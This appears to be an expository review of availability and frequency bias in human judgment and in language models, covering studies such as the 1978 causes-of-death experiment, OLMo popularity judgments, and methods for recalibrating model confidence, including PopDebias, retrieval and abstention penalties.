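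Partial ignorance can be an advantage when people judge by recognition. Suppose a person recognizes half of a country's cities. About half of all pairs then contain exactly one city the person recognizes, and choosing that city is right 80% of the time. In a quarter of the pairs, both cities are unfamiliar, so the person guesses and is right 50% of the time. In the last quarter, both are familiar, and other knowledge gives the right answer 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 60, or 67.5%. A person who recognizes every city must rely on other knowledge for every pair and scores 60%.

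The reference entry *Recognition heuristic* describes a result in which Americans were better at comparing the sizes of German cities than American ones, and Germans were better with American cities. But these experiments may not isolate the effect of recognition. Oppenheimer (2003) objected that most people who recognize Berlin also know it is one of Germany's largest cities, so almost any theory of judgment would predict that they choose it. Richter and Spaeth, in *Recognition is used as one cue among others*, found that people combined recognition with other knowledge, including in the city-size task.

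Recognition is useful for some judgements but not others. People tend to write more about larger cities, so a familiar city name is evidence of a large population. Dante's fame, however, is no evidence of who his landlord was. Familiarity could therefore be a reasonable basis for a language model's estimate of a city's population but a poor basis for its confidence that it can state a particular fact correctly.

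### Causes of death

The best-known evidence that media coverage distorts people's estimates comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. In one experiment, they gave people the yearly number of US deaths from one cause and asked them to estimate the number from 40 others. The researchers also went through 184 issues of a local daily newspaper and counted the deaths it reported. These are some of the results for the group that learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year:

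| Cause | US deaths per year | Deaths reported in the newspaper | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 36 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 4 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 1 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 278 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 29 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 0 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 12 | 10,668 |

People overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated how often common ones do. Like the hard-easy effect, this could happen even without uneven coverage, because estimates are imperfectly correlated with the true frequencies.

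People also gave higher estimates for tornadoes, floods and cancer than for other causes of death of similar frequency, and lower estimates for asthma, diabetes and heart disease. The number of deaths reported in the newspaper predicted these differences better than any other single measure. There were exceptions, such as lightning, which is dramatic but got low estimates.

Lichtenstein and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by warning people about publicity and vivid memories. In one test, they showed people earlier estimates that had been badly wrong and asked for better ones. People who were warned moved closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who were not.

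Later data do not support the common conclusion that people's estimates repeat the distortions of the news. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the original results together with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. In all three, the media gave too much coverage to dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and tornadoes, and too little to undramatic ones, such as diabetes. But people's estimates showed the same pattern only in the original study. The combined data were about seven times as likely if people's estimates have no such difference between dramatic and undramatic causes as if they do.

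People's estimates instead followed the deaths they could recall among their friends, relatives and acquaintances. Pachur suggests that people discount examples from the media as a poor sample. The analysis compared the order in which people ranked the causes, so it could have missed distortions that changed the size of an estimate without changing the order. News coverage could also still affect how worried people are.

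### A distorted record and a distorted reading

An estimate of how common something is can be wrong because the record is unrepresentative, as when a newspaper reports homicides more readily than suicides. It can also be wrong because the reader draws the wrong conclusion from the record.

Homicides made up 43% of all deaths from homicide and suicide, but 91% of those reported in the newspaper. People's average estimates implied a share of 56%, which was somewhat too high but much closer to the true share than to the newspaper's.

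If a language model trained only on that newspaper put the share at 91%, it would match the newspaper's record exactly. The estimate would be badly wrong about the country, but the error would come from the text. If the model put the share at 97%, it would also be overstating the figure in the text. Both answers are too high, so comparing the model's answer with official statistics cannot separate these two errors. A researcher also needs to know what the training text contained.

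A model trained only on text is more exposed than people are to the news's distorted picture of how common different causes of death are, because it has no acquaintances whose deaths could outweigh the coverage. However, its corpus may also contain mortality tables and medical articles. The model could learn to base its estimates on those sources, much as people seem to rely on deaths in their own circle.

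The distortion also depends on the kind of text. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared a fan-compiled database of film deaths with US statistics for the ten leading causes. Films strongly overrepresented suicide, which the newspaper in the 1970s reported far less often than homicide. In a corpus that combines news reports with film summaries, such errors may partly cancel out, so newspaper coverage alone is not enough to infer a model's bias.

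### The analogy with language models

Some writers treat availability bias in models as an established fact. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) describes it as a tendency to prioritize information that is accessible or prevalent in the training data, and illustrates it with an answer from GPT-3. But a tendency to give common answers is not the same as misjudging frequency by ease of recall. The full analogy needs three premises:

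1. The training text covers some things out of proportion to how common they are.
2. A model retrieves what it has read often more easily than what it has read rarely.
3. The model takes ease of retrieval as a sign that something is common, or that an answer is true.

The premise about coverage is well supported for newspapers and films, and web corpora contain a great deal of news. But uneven coverage alone doesn't show that a corpus is distorted. Text mentions Los Angeles more often than a small town partly because more people live there and more happens there. To show distortion, researchers have to compare the corpus's counts with an outside measure of how common each thing is.

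The evidence that exposure helps retrieval is strong. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents and retrained their model, it failed on questions it had previously answered correctly. Calderon and colleagues found that even a recent model recalls popular facts more reliably than rare ones it has also stored. Some theories assume this effect. Hu and colleagues, for example, call a cue a shortcut when it leads to a more common association than the right cue does, and they use corpus frequencies as proxies for the probabilities a model learns in pretraining.

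There is little direct evidence that models judge frequency by ease of retrieval, and it is not obvious what ease would mean for a model. For a person, it means speed or low effort, but a standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however famous the subject is. The known-entity features in Claude and Gemma may be a counterpart to a feeling of familiarity, but the experiments linked them to whether a model answers, not to its estimates of how common things are.

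Even in people, the ease of recalling examples is hard to separate from the number recalled, because people who recall examples easily usually recall more of them. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two by asking people to list a set number of examples, a method that Bet On It's *Give Me A Dozen Examples* introduces through Daniel Kahneman's account. People who had to recall 12 times they had been assertive later rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six. The last few examples were hard to find, and people apparently took this difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive.

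A model could make the same wrong estimates as a person without anything like the feeling that examples come to mind easily. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, so the model may learn these frequencies directly. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people can sometimes judge how often an item was repeated with something like a counter instead of by availability. If a model has learned that its corpus mentions homicide ten times as often as suicide, it may overestimate how common homicide is even if it recalls both equally easily.

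One could adapt Schwarz's experiment to a model by asking it to list three or twelve air disasters and then estimate how common they are. A higher estimate after twelve would suggest that the model was using the number of examples, while a lower one would be closer to the human result. But the model's own list would be part of its prompt, so the experiment would also test how it responds to recent text. Varying the difficulty of recall while keeping the number of examples fixed would be more informative.

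### Popularity judgments in OLMo

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model's judgements of how well known things are depend on how often they appear in its training text. The study used two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose complete training corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens is public.

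The researchers randomly sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types from Wikidata: people, places, organizations, works of art and products. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, and counted how often each entity appeared in the corpus. They then kept the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent entities of each type, 2,000 in all.

The researchers asked the models about popularity in two ways. In the direct method, a model scored each entity from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three attempts. In the pairwise method, it chose the more popular of two entities, also in three attempts. The researchers combined these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each entity the strength that best fits its wins and losses, much like a chess rating.

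These are the average rank correlations with corpus frequency across the five types:

| | All 400 entities of a type | 200 least frequent | 200 most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judgments, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| Direct scores, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise judgments, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Direct scores, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

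The correlation of 0.795 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers left out the 4,600 entities of each type that lay between the two groups. Ranking every frequent entity above every infrequent one, but ordering each group at random, would give a correlation of 0.75. The figure therefore mainly shows that the model can tell very well-known entities from very obscure ones. The correlations within each group, which better measure finer judgments, are much lower.

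Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments agree more closely with corpus frequency than with Wikipedia popularity. Their main table cannot establish this, because it gives only correlations with corpus frequency (0.795 for the judgments and 0.755 for Wikipedia page views). It does not give the correlation between the judgments and page views.

If the two averages applied to a single set of entities, the missing correlation between the model's judgments and Wikipedia page views could mathematically lie anywhere from 0.20 to nearly 1. The judgments might therefore correlate more strongly with page views than with corpus frequency. A proper comparison would report this correlation, or test whether corpus frequency still predicts the judgments among entities with similar page views.

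The researchers also infer from the low correlation of 0.101 that page views are unreliable for obscure entities. But the 200 least frequent entities probably differ little in how often they appear, so small counting errors could change their order. The low correlation may reflect errors in either the page views or the frequency counts.

The judgments could correlate perfectly with corpus frequency and still be accurate, because frequent entities tend to be popular. The direct prompt also included an instruction to estimate popularity "based on your data and general knowledge", which encourages the model to use its training data. Rank correlations cannot show overestimation because they ignore the size of the scores, so a model that scored every entity 300 points too high would have the same correlation.

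It is also unclear how the models reached their judgments. They may have learned how often each entity appears in the corpus, or they may have read direct evidence of popularity, such as that a singer sold 50 million records. The larger model's judgments followed the corpus more closely, which fits both explanations. The study is good evidence that exposure and judged popularity rise together, but not that the models judge by ease of retrieval.

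### Tests that researchers call "availability"

Availability tests on language models often do not measure corpus frequency. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases using 30,000 pairs of prompts about management decisions. Both prompts in a pair describe the same decision, but one adds something that should trigger the bias. The bias score compares the two answers and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference.

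The availability test puts a recent example in the prompt. For instance, the prompt might mention that a supplier has just gone bankrupt, then ask how likely another supplier is to fail. The model and its training text are the same with or without the example, so corpus frequency cannot explain a difference between the answers. The test measures how much the example influences the model's answer. Some influence may be justified, since one bankruptcy can be a sign of trouble throughout an industry.

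This resembles one use of the term "availability bias" for humans, because recent events are often easy to remember. But a model might react strongly to an example in its prompt and still have accurate estimates of how common bankruptcies are, or it might ignore the example and have badly distorted estimates.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups biases from availability research with others in a family called information processing and salience. Its test for this family checks whether a model's preference between two options depends on which comes first. Order affected 30% of choices for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. These effects are large, but they concern the position of text in a prompt, not its frequency in the corpus.

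In another part of the study, the researchers added one of two instructions about ease of recall to the same task. One said that vivid or recent events often feel more common than they are, and the other said that ease of recall is not a reliable sign of frequency. Simple classifiers used a model's internal state to identify which kind of instruction it had received, with an average accuracy of 97.8% across all four families of bias. This is weak evidence of availability bias, because the instructions can change a model's internal state even if the model doesn't use ease of recall in its own judgments.

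An earlier experiment comes closer to testing corpus frequency. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) asked OpenAI's Codex, a code-writing model, to write programs that combine two operations. Some programs had to transform each number and then combine the results, as in adding the squares of the inputs. Others had to combine the numbers first, as in squaring their sum. Programmers more often transform first, for example when calculating distances, so Jones and Steinhardt expected this order to be more common in the training code.

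Across 12 combinations of operations, Codex's accuracy was 50% when the program had to transform the inputs before combining them and 17% when it had to combine them first. Where reversing the order led to errors, 75% of the outputs were the correct program for the more common order. For example, when asked to square a sum, Codex named the function correctly but wrote code that added the squares.

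A common solution overriding the request would produce this pattern. But Jones and Steinhardt did not count the two orders in Codex's training data, so the role of frequency is a conjecture. The less usual order might also be harder for the model to interpret or produce. Codex was also not estimating how common anything was, so the experiment is less like people's estimates of causes of death than like the frequency prior in factual questions, where a model gives a common answer despite evidence in the prompt.

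### Widely reported and little-reported events

There is little evidence on whether models overestimate how often widely reported events occur. None of the experiments described above compared models' estimates of how often causes of death or disasters occur with their coverage in the training text. Mozafari and colleagues studied only entities and left events to future work. Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 about natural disasters, but they measured the accuracy of its descriptions, not its judgements of how common such disasters are.

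Repeating the 1978 study with a language model would be an obvious first test, but a good result would be hard to interpret. Official figures for the leading causes of death appear in many documents, so a model may remember them, as some reasoning models did with life tables in the LifeEval test. According to Pachur, textbooks and popular books have also repeated the study's conclusion for decades, so a model may know the errors people reportedly make as well.

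A more informative test would use events with reliable but little-known statistics, such as particular kinds of workplace accident in one region. Researchers could count the reports of each event in an open corpus, ask the model how often each event happens, and check whether it gives higher estimates for the more widely reported of equally common events. Asking for a range as well as a single number would show whether the model is also too confident in its estimates.

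Controlled training could show whether a model's errors come from skewed training text or from how the model learns from it. Researchers could invent a country where floods and fires each kill 100 people a year, then train a model on reports that cover 90 of the flood deaths and 10 of the fire deaths. If the model attributed 90% of the combined deaths to floods, it would be matching the coverage. A higher estimate would mean that it exaggerated the imbalance, and one closer to 50% would mean that it discounted it. Researchers could then add one table of official statistics to the training text and measure how often the reports must be repeated before the model favours them over the table.

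## Methods for correcting answers and confidence

Adding official statistics to the training text, or repeating parts of that text, can change what a model learns, but only the model's developer can do this. Most proposed corrections work on a finished model. Some change the model's answers by reducing its bias toward common ones. Recalibration keeps the answer but changes the confidence attached to it, and error detection flags answers that are probably wrong. A model can also rely less on its memory by looking facts up or declining to answer.

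### Dividing out the frequency prior

In 2021, two groups proposed similar ways to remove a model's preference for common answers. Both methods divide an answer's probability by the probability the model gives it when there is no question.

Zhao and colleagues called their version contextual calibration. They kept the instructions and examples in the prompt but replaced the text that the model had to classify with something meaningless, such as "N/A":

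corrected score = P(answer | text) ÷ P(answer | meaningless text)

Suppose a model has to sort the sentence "She has painted in oils since 1960" into one of three categories. With invented numbers, the correction works like this:

| | Book | Artist | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the sentence | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Probability with "N/A" | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected score | 0.83 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
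| Score rescaled to total 100% | 25% | 60% | 15% |

The sentence doubles the probability of "artist" and lowers that of "book", so the correction changes the answer from "book" to "artist".

Zhao and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 30 percentage points for GPT-2 and GPT-3. These gains do not measure the effect of corpus frequency alone, because the division also removes preferences that come from the prompt, such as a tendency to repeat the category of the last example.

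Holtzman and colleagues' version is called domain-conditional PMI, short for pointwise mutual information. It replaces the question with a short neutral phrase that suits the task, such as "the answer is":

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral phrase)

Subtracting the logarithms has the same effect as dividing the probabilities.

Both methods keep the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule but discard the base rate, so all answers start out equally likely. This is reasonable when each answer is correct equally often, as in Zhao and colleagues' test with 14 categories, but otherwise it loses useful information.

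In the invented basketball league, 80 players come from Los Angeles. Suppose one comes from a small town, and a clue about a player is twice as likely if he comes from the town as if he comes from Los Angeles. The odds still favor Los Angeles by 40 to 1. If the model divides out the prior, the odds favor the town by 2 to 1. Discarding base rates this way may be why Holtzman and colleagues' correction lowered accuracy on the ARC Easy questions.

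### How PopDebias works

PopDebias, which Abdallah and colleagues proposed in August 2026, removes only part of the preference for popular answers, and the amount varies from question to question. It applies to multiple-choice questions and measures the popularity of each option by Wikipedia page views:

1. Read the probability that the model gives to each option.
2. Estimate a bias strength, b, for the question.
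3. Multiply each option's probability by 1 − b × (its popularity ÷ the highest popularity among the options), then rescale the results to total 100%.
4. Move all the probabilities closer together. The shift is larger when b is high, when the model is confident, and when one or two options are much more popular than the rest.

A small regression model estimates b. Its inputs are the variation in popularity among the options, the highest popularity, the popularity and rank of the language model's preferred option, and the language model's confidence in that option. The researchers fit the regression on questions with known answers to predict how much more popular the language model's choice is than the correct answer. If the prediction is negative, they set b to zero and make no correction.

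Abdallah and colleagues give a worked example in which C is the correct answer:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Probability before correction | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Multiplier when b = 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Probability after step 3 | 22% | 27% | 30% | 21% |

The model's answer changes from A to C, which is an improvement. But the calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so if A had been correct, the same calculation would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

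### Why the reported gains are so large

The largest reported gain is 54.1 points. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 85.2% on MuSiQue questions where every wrong option was more popular than the correct one. A program that always chose the least popular option would score 100% on these questions without reading them.

Most of this gain must come from the popularity scores, not from knowledge the model already had. DeepSeek-V2-Lite could answer only 29.5% of the MuSiQue questions without seeing options. After correction, it scored far higher than the 58.7% reported for Claude 4.5 Sonnet when the wrong options were popular.

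The average gains for the 22 models depended heavily on how the researchers chose the wrong options. Accuracy rose from 43.8% to 75.8% when the wrong options were the most popular ones available, but only from 42.5% to 49.6% when they were chosen at random. Even the random condition favored the method, because the researchers had kept only questions with at least three wrong answers more popular than the correct one.

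PopDebias still raised accuracy from 43.3% to 45.8% when the wrong options were meant to be less popular than the correct answer. Abdallah and colleagues take this small gain as evidence that PopDebias corrects only when popularity conflicts with the truth, but the formula suggests another explanation.

The multiplier in step 3 is smaller for more popular options, so PopDebias can only change an answer to a less popular option. It therefore can't make a right answer wrong when the correct option is the least popular, or a wrong answer right when the correct option is the most popular. On questions where the correct option really was the most popular, PopDebias can only have lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. The gain in that condition almost certainly came from questions with too few unpopular wrong answers, where the researchers had used random options instead.

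The researchers set aside 10% of the data by default to fit the regression, but their description of the method does not specify whether these questions had the same kind of wrong options as the test. If they did, the regression could have learned from the answer key that correct answers in that condition were always less popular than the wrong ones. A stronger test would fit PopDebias once, on a mixture of option sets, and then apply it to questions from an ordinary exam.

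In ordinary exams, answer options that are more common in a corpus may be more likely to be correct. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, studied university questions on biopsychology and immunopharmacology and a public set of school science questions. For each question, they retrieved text passages related to the options, without using the question, and matched each passage to the most similar option. Correct answers matched significantly more passages than wrong ones in all three sets. With Wikipedia as the source, always choosing the option with the most passages gave scores up to 9.0% above random guessing.

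This measure differs from page views, so the result does not show exactly what PopDebias would do on those exams. But a regression trained on questions with obscure correct answers would probably move models away from many right answers, so PopDebias needs labelled questions that resemble the ones users will ask.

The reported improvements in calibration also depend on the test. For Llama-3-8B on EntityQuestions with popular wrong options, PopDebias reduced ECE from 0.194 to 0.064. Nearly all of this improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 64.2% to 79.1%, while average confidence fell only from 83.6% to 82.8%. In the same condition, DeepSeek-V2-Lite became more poorly calibrated. Its accuracy rose to 90.6% but its confidence rose only to 53.4%, which increased its underconfidence from 9 points to 37.

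Prompts had much smaller effects. Abdallah and colleagues warned four models that popular options might be wrong, or asked them to think through each option. On MuSiQue, these prompts changed accuracy by −4 to +4 points. Adding five or ten worked examples raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. The models may have been unable to follow the warning, or popularity may not have been the main cause of their errors.

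### Recalibrating confidence

Recalibration compares a model's past confidence with its accuracy and uses the difference to adjust its confidence in new answers. If a model's answers at 90% confidence have been right 60% of the time, the simplest correction is to report 60% instead.

In *Popular but Wrong*, the revised version of their study of films, songs and basketball players, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) added popularity to this kind of correction. They trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was correct, using the model's token probabilities and up to three popularity measures: the popularity of the question's entity, the popularity of the answer, and how often the two appear together. They trained a separate network for each model and subject on half of the answers and tested it on the other half.

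With all three measures, average ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050 and average confidence in wrong answers from 76.5% to 25.4%. But most of this improvement did not require popularity. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on confidence alone, and tried isotonic regression, a standard method that maps confidence to accuracy without reversing the order of any two answers.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
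|---|---|---|
| Original token probabilities | 0.356 | 0.839 |
| Isotonic regression on confidence | 0.038 | 0.837 |
| Network with confidence alone | 0.052 | 0.840 |
| Network with confidence and co-occurrence | 0.050 | 0.877 |

A correction based on confidence alone reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.052, and isotonic regression reduced it more than popularity did. The models had been overconfident almost everywhere, so lowering their confidence removed most of the error, whatever its cause. The fall in ECE is therefore weak evidence that popularity had caused the overconfidence.

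Popularity improved discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. Recalibration on confidence alone can improve discrimination only slightly, because two answers with the same original confidence receive the same new confidence. Co-occurrence can distinguish between such answers. For example, a model might name the directors of two films with 80% confidence each. If nine Wikipedia articles mention the first film with its supposed director and none mention the second film with its supposed director, the first answer is more likely to be right.

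For these questions, however, counting co-occurrence is close to looking up the answer. A Wikipedia article about a film usually names its director, so a wrong director will often appear in no article that mentions the film. Co-occurrence alone correctly sorted 87.6% of answers about films into right and wrong, compared with 81.9% for the model's confidence. The gain in discrimination may therefore come mostly from checking facts against Wikipedia, not from correcting a bias toward frequent answers.

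Popularity helped much less with basketball players' birthplaces than with films, as few articles mention both the player and the city. Using all three measures raised the share of correctly sorted answers from 68.7% to 71.8% for birthplaces and from 81.9% to 91.4% for films.

Ni and colleagues had balanced the data for models with very high or low accuracy so that half of those models' answers were right. When they kept the original proportions, using co-occurrence raised AUROC from 0.835 to 0.876 but also raised ECE slightly, from 0.031 to 0.041.

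The benefits also shrank when a network was applied to a subject it had not been trained on. Co-occurrence then raised AUROC only from 0.828 to 0.845, and it increased ECE from 0.137 to 0.147. It helped more when the network was applied to a different language model, raising AUROC from 0.830 to 0.861 and lowering ECE from 0.114 to 0.106. A correction trained on film directors may therefore be of little use for birthplaces, even in the same model.

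Ni and colleagues also had the language models estimate popularity, which requires no external data. Across the three subjects, this raised the share of correctly sorted answers from 77.1% to 79.0%, while the external measures raised it to 83.7%. We would expect this smaller gain if the external co-occurrence counts work partly as a fact check, because a model that wrongly names someone as a film's director may also overestimate how many articles mention the person and the film together.

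### Separate corrections for popular and obscure entities

A single correction for all questions can leave famous and obscure entities with opposite errors. Group-wise recalibration fits a separate correction for each group. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, developed a version for open questions. Their basic method has three steps:

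1. Divide labelled questions and answers into groups.
2. Within each group, sort the answers by confidence and divide them into bins of about equal size.
3. When the model gives a new answer, find its group and bin, and replace its confidence with the share of past answers there that were right.

They grouped questions by text similarity, so questions on related topics tended to fall together. On five sets of questions, their methods improved calibration within these groups by around 10–40%. The same procedure works with any grouping that researchers fix in advance, including one based on popularity.

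Correcting confidence separately for each popularity group helps when the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy for famous and obscure entities. Suppose that answers given with 80% confidence are right 90% of the time for famous entities and 50% of the time for obscure ones, and that the two groups are equally large. A single correction would change 80% to 70% for all these answers, which is 20 points too low for famous entities and 20 points too high for obscure ones. Separate corrections would give 90% and 50%. They would also improve discrimination, because the answers about famous entities, which are right more often, would now have higher confidence than the answers about obscure ones.

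*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* found that answers about popular entities were more accurate than answers about obscure ones at the same confidence, which suggests that real models need separate corrections for the two groups. A single correction may be enough if a model's confidence already separates them. For example, if the model gives answers about popular entities 90% confidence and answers about obscure ones 60%, one correction could lower 90% to 85% and 60% to 20%.

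Each popularity group needs enough labelled answers. Five groups with ten bins each and 50 answers per bin would require 2,500 answers. Manggala and colleagues reduce the risk of fitting noise in small groups by first fitting a smooth correction that shares information across groups, then dividing the answers into bins.

An answer key that marks right answers as wrong would leave the corrected model underconfident, mostly about obscure entities, and more data would not fix this.

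Grouping questions by an entity's popularity also fails to separate well-known facts about a famous person from little-known ones. Questions about Dante's birthplace and his landlord would fall in the same group. If most questions in that group were easy, the model's confidence about the landlord would stay too high. Grouping questions by how often the entity and the answer appear together in the corpus would separate these cases better.

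### Detecting errors by removing keywords

Recalibration is least useful when a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. On questions about pairs of scientists, for example, confidence based on repeated answers barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In September 2026, Tong and colleagues proposed a detection method that instead tests which words in the question support the answer.

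In one example, a question's mention of Warner Bros. Records may lead a model to choose Eric Clapton when the correct answer is Rod Stewart. If the researcher removes the record label from the question, the remaining clue about the All-Stars can lead the model to Stewart.

If the model had chosen Stewart at first, it would probably have done so mainly because of the clue about the All-Stars. Without that clue, the label fits both musicians, so the model should become unsure instead of switching firmly to Clapton.

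To look for this difference, the method tests the keywords in two rounds:

1. Measure how strongly the model prefers its answer to the alternative.
2. Neutralize each keyword in turn and record how much the preference changes.
3. Remove an influential keyword from the question, then repeat the test on the remaining ones.
4. Give the results of both rounds to a classifier, trained on labelled answers, which predicts whether the original answer was right.

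With Llama 3.1 8B, the method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on ScientistQA questions where the model knew the relevant facts, according to a separate test. On the full set, which included facts the model did not know, AUROC was 0.794. The difference makes sense, because removing a misleading keyword cannot reveal knowledge the model lacks.

A classifier trained only on questions about scientists also worked on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, with an AUROC of 0.931, so it did not depend on memorizing particular scientists. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the method scored only 0.747, compared with 0.806 for the best detector based on the model's internal state, possibly because errors in a long calculation don't depend on any single keyword.

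Checking the answer against reliable reference text can work better than keyword removal, which is more useful when no such text is available. A detector called MiniCheck, which received both scientists' full profiles after the model had answered, scored 0.926 on the questions with known facts and 0.987 on the full set.

The method needs access to the model's internal representation of each word and its token probabilities, so a user with only a chat window cannot apply it. It also needs an alternative answer to compare, which another language model has to supply for open questions. Testing every keyword in a ten-keyword question takes 100 runs over two rounds, because the researcher removes each keyword and then tests the other nine. Tong and colleagues used attention or gradients to choose the most promising keywords first, and AUROC on the questions with known facts fell only slightly,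 to 0.906 or 0.905.

Keyword removal reveals that a misleading association influenced the answer, but it does not show that corpus frequency caused the error. The association could instead come from the prompt's wording or from post-training.

### Looking facts up

A model that answers from a retrieved document depends less on what it learned in training. But a misleading document can override a correct memory, so Mallen and colleagues used retrieval only for questions about entities below a popularity threshold. They set a separate threshold for each kind of relation, using questions with known answers.

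GPT-3 davinci-003 answered about 10% of PopQA questions correctly on its own but wrongly with retrieval. The best version of the adaptive method reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions the same. Current models know many more facts, so the best popularity threshold for using retrieval would now be lower.

Popularity is a useful trigger for looking up an answer because it does not depend on the model's own confidence, which may be wrong. However, a threshold based on Dante's popularity would never prompt the model to look up obscure facts about him, such as who his landlord was.

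*QuCo-RAG* (2025) partly addresses this problem with direct counts from a corpus of 4 trillion tokens. It retrieves documents when the question contains a rare entity. It also checks each new statement as the model writes, and retrieves again if the entities in the statement never appear together in the corpus. In tests on OLMo 2 models, it was 5–12 points more accurate on multi-step questions than the best earlier methods.

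Co-occurrence counts can catch unsupported combinations of names, but they are weak protection against a wrong answer that is itself a common association. If a model invented a landlord for Dante, a co-occurrence check would probably find no text that mentions both. But it would miss the error that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because many texts mention him with that city.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering helped Gemini-3-Pro recall some rare facts it had stored. Letting a model reason before it decides whether to search could therefore avoid some searches.

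### Rewarding abstention

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, guessing never lowers the score. Even a guess with an 8% chance of being right earns 0.08 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) proposed that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and penalize wrong answers accordingly. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. For an answer with probability p of being right:

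expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or +0.2 points. With a 70% chance, the expected score is −0.2 points, so the model scores better by abstaining.

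Kalai and colleagues argue for changing the scoring of widely used tests instead of only adding new tests for hallucination. As long as the main tests reward guessing, developers have a reason to train models that guess.

Stating a penalty in the prompt works only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the earlier invented example, a model had 60% confidence and 20% accuracy on questions about obscure subjects. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. The model would keep answering these questions when it should abstain, because its confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points per answer, while its actual accuracy would produce an average loss of 0.6.

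Training with the same penalty could correct this, because answering such questions would repeatedly lower the model's reward. Recalibration could also raise the model's score to zero by lowering its confidence to 20%, which would make it abstain. But users would lose the 20 correct answers in every 100 along with the 80 wrong ones, and the best threshold depends on how much an error would harm them.

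Abstaining whenever an entity is obscure would work poorly, because the model would withhold rare facts it had learned and still guess at little-known details about famous people, such as who their landlords were.

### Choosing a method

The methods need different data and access, and each can make something worse. Some can be combined. For example, a developer could recalibrate a model's confidence, then have the model search for a fact or abstain when its confidence is low.

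| Method | Data needed | Access needed | What can improve | What can get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration and domain-conditional PMI | A neutral text or phrase | Token probabilities | Answers distorted by common words | Answers for which base rates are informative |
| PopDebias | Page views for each option and labelled questions | Option probabilities | Accuracy when correct answers are obscure | Accuracy when correct answers are popular |
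| Recalibration on confidence alone | Labelled answers | A confidence score | ECE | Calibration on new kinds of question |
| Recalibration with popularity | Labelled answers and popularity or co-occurrence counts | A confidence score | Discrimination | ECE, slightly, in some tests |
| Group-wise recalibration | Many labelled answers in each group | A confidence score | Calibration within groups | Confidence in groups with little data or a faulty answer key |
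| Keyword removal | Labelled answers and an alternative answer | The model's internal state and token probabilities | Detection of errors on facts the model knows | Computing cost |
| Adaptive retrieval | Popularity or corpus counts and a document collection | The prompt | Accuracy on rare facts | Right answers that a misleading document overrides |
| Abstention with penalties | A penalty that reflects the cost of errors | The prompt, or training | Number of wrong answers | Number of right answers |
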